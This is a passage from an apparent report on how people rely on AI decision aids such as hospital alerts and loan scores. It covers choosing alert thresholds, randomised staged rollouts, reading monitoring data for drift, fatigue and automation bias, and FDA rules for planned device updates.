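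One reply is that a trial can measure a support factor by varying it. Deaton and Cartwright themselves describe the American negative income tax experiments of the 1960s and 1970s, in which researchers gave different groups different combinations of guaranteed income and tax rate to estimate how work responded to each. A hospital could likewise assign doctors to several alert thresholds and plot compliance against the share of alerts that were correct. Two thresholds would give only two points on this reliance curve, and a third would help show whether compliance declines steadily or collapses when the share of correct alerts falls below some level.

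Agarwal and colleagues provide the best evidence that such a curve can predict new results. In the first stage of their experiment, each participant judged 30 statements and saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The researchers plotted how often people were right at each displayed probability and used this curve to predict accuracy under five policies for sharing the AI's estimates, some of which automated the cases where the AI was confident. In the second stage, participants judged eight statements under each policy, and all five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy.

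For an alert, the displayed probability corresponds to the share of alerts that are correct, so this is close to the curve a hospital needs. But the method assumes that people respond only to that probability. This assumption fails if, as in Raji and Liu's model, each response also depends on earlier predictions. Participants could also read the probability on the screen, whereas a doctor usually has to learn from experience how often alerts are right. Both stages used the same task and recruitment website, so the success is weak evidence that the method would work for other kinds of staff.

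A hospital that borrows another hospital's reliance curve should treat it as a first guess, because an estimate from one setting may not hold in another. Deaton and Cartwright discuss the RAND health insurance experiment, which found that medical spending fell by 0.1% to 0.2% for each 1% rise in the share patients paid. Policy analysts came to treat this figure as a universal constant, but recent studies have reportedly failed to replicate it.

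### Choosing a threshold when people respond to it

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) offers a way to choose a threshold for people who weigh evidence badly. The aid shows them only whether its score is above or below the threshold.

Suppose software gives a loan applicant a 55% chance of repaying, and wrongly refusing a loan is as bad as wrongly granting one. A loan officer who sees the exact score but gives too much weight to her own doubts refuses the loan. If she sees only that the score is above 50%, she approves it, because the score could also be as high as 95%. Hiding the exact score therefore improves her decision about this applicant, and she approves applicants at 95% either way.

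Moving the threshold changes both which cases get a "yes" and who follows the message, because a higher threshold makes a "yes" more convincing and a "no" less so. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the best threshold is close to the point where someone who knew only the score would switch decisions, under two main conditions: small movements of the threshold must not greatly change who follows the message, and the people who follow it must resemble those who don't. That point is 50% when false alarms and misses are equally bad, and lower when misses do more harm.

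They tested the method on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice cases, each specialist decided 50 real past applications, ten in each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's exact score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% |
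| Whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% threshold beat the exact score by 4 percentage points (margin of error about 3.3 points). The difference was 2.9 points after adjustment for differences between applications. Specialists also decided about three seconds faster. The other two thresholds did no better than giving no advice, so simplifying the score did not help by itself.

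As the threshold rose, specialists approved more of the applicants who got a "yes" and more of those who got a "no", much as the theory predicts. Some of this would have happened anyway, because applicants with higher scores tend to have better applications.

The experiment suited the method unusually well because the specialists had no useful information that the software lacked, and the software alone would have been right 82% of the time. Anything that made them follow the software more closely would therefore have helped. In the fact-checking experiment, where people did add information, Agarwal and colleagues found that showing the exact probability was the best way to inform people, although a three-level "stoplight" did almost as well. Dreyfuss and Hoong also told specialists the threshold and the software's accuracy. The whole session took about an hour, so their results do not show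 how a threshold would affect someone who had spent months dealing with the software's false alarms.

A hospital could start from the score-only switching point and calculate the added detections and needless actions at a few nearby thresholds, assuming compliance at the trial's level and then well below it. It should drop any threshold that would produce more alerts than staff have time for, and randomise doctors among the rest.

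### Introducing the aid in stages

Few organisations can switch an aid on everywhere at once, so managers can choose at random who gets it first. They can keep a small group without the aid until the end of the rollout, and run it on that group's cases without showing the group its output. This group shows how decisions and outcomes would have changed without the aid, and the hidden output shows whether the aid's errors have changed.

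Withholding the aid from a small group of doctors gives a rough estimate of its effect. Suppose 100 doctors see 200 patients each, 70% of decisions are right, and differences between doctors account for 5% of the variation in whether decisions are right. Withholding the aid from ten doctors gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points for its effect, compared with 2.1 points if half of the doctors go without. A group of ten would be enough to detect a serious failure but not a modest decline. Records of each doctor's decisions before the rollout would make the estimate more precise.

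Once nearly everyone has the aid, managers can hide it in a random 5% of cases, which hardly changes exposure. In the earlier example, which used the exposure version of Raji and Liu's model, this would reduce the bias from 4 points to 0.4. However, doctors may have lost some skill at working alone, so this check cannot fully replace a comparison with people who have never used the aid. Managers also need to decide in advance how strong the evidence of benefit or harm must be to end either comparison.

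### Reading the monitoring data

Besides the alert rate, managers should track the share of alerts that are correct, compliance with true and false alerts, and patient outcomes. Staff should also review a random sample of patients without alerts, because otherwise nobody would look for cases the aid missed. At the trial threshold, about 11 of 500 such patients would have the condition.

The overall compliance rate can be misleading because the same rate can go with different numbers of added detections. In the trial, doctors acted on 72 of 80 true alerts and 34 of 45 false ones, or 85% of all alerts. Suppose that a year later they act on 88 of 125, or 70%. If those 88 are 72 true alerts and 16 false ones, the doctors have learned to recognise false alarms, and the aid still adds 24 detections. If they are 60 true alerts and 28 false ones, the aid adds only 12.

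The common problems tend to leave different traces:

| Likely problem | Alerts | Response to alerts | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Alert rate or correct-alert share changes | Steady at first | The silent aid shows the same change in the held-back group |
| Alert fatigue | Steady, or more false alarms | Falls for true alerts as well as false ones | The fall is largest among people who have seen the most false alarms, and continues in quiet weeks |
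| Overload | Often more alerts per person | Falls or slows in busy weeks | Response recovers when staff have more time |
| Automation bias | Steady | Rises for false alerts | People miss more cases when the aid is silent |

Several problems can occur together. For example, drift may increase false alarms, which then cause fatigue and take up staff time. An update that makes more alerts correct without reducing their number can help separate fatigue from overload, because it should ease the distrust behind fatigue but not the workload. After the alert threshold changes, managers should compare responses only for patients with similar scores.

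Even a serious loss of benefit can cause only a small drop in the share of true alerts that doctors act on, because they would have treated most of these patients anyway. At the lower threshold, doctors would act on 90% of true alerts if compliance held, 87% at the break-even point and 76% if compliance among patients they would otherwise miss fell to 40%. To distinguish 90% from 87%, a hospital would need about 500 true alerts from roughly 5,600 patients, and more if some doctors respond much less than others.

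### Planned updates and new trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical decision aids as devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers updates that a manufacturer plans in advance. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* reports that such a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) reports that manufacturers can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one, although some modifications still require one. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the device must remain safe and effective and that the guidance is not binding.

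Rules on monitoring are less settled. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use, including after they reach the market. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the agency still planned to issue a final version. The FDA has also asked for public comment on how to measure these devices' performance (Fenwick, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*).

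A manufacturer could use the break-even calculation when writing a change plan. If the share of correct alerts in a trial ranged from 33% to 64%, for example, the plan could allow threshold changes that keep the share within that range and require a new study of doctors' responses for changes that move it outside. Courts and universities, whose aids are not medical devices, could set similar limits for themselves.

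A change in the base rate or case mix usually calls for a new calculation, not a new trial, as long as the correct-alert share and the number of alerts per person stay within the range already tested. A new trial is justified when:

- either figure moves outside that range
- a new model version makes its errors on different patients
- the display changes substantially, or staff have to answer alerts they could previously ignore
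- the aid moves to staff with different training, workloads or access to other evidence
- the comparison with the held-back group no longer supports a benefit, and fixing the apparent cause does not restore it

The hospital can test a new threshold, model version or display without taking the aid away from anyone, by randomly assigning some current users to the new version and leaving the others on the old one.
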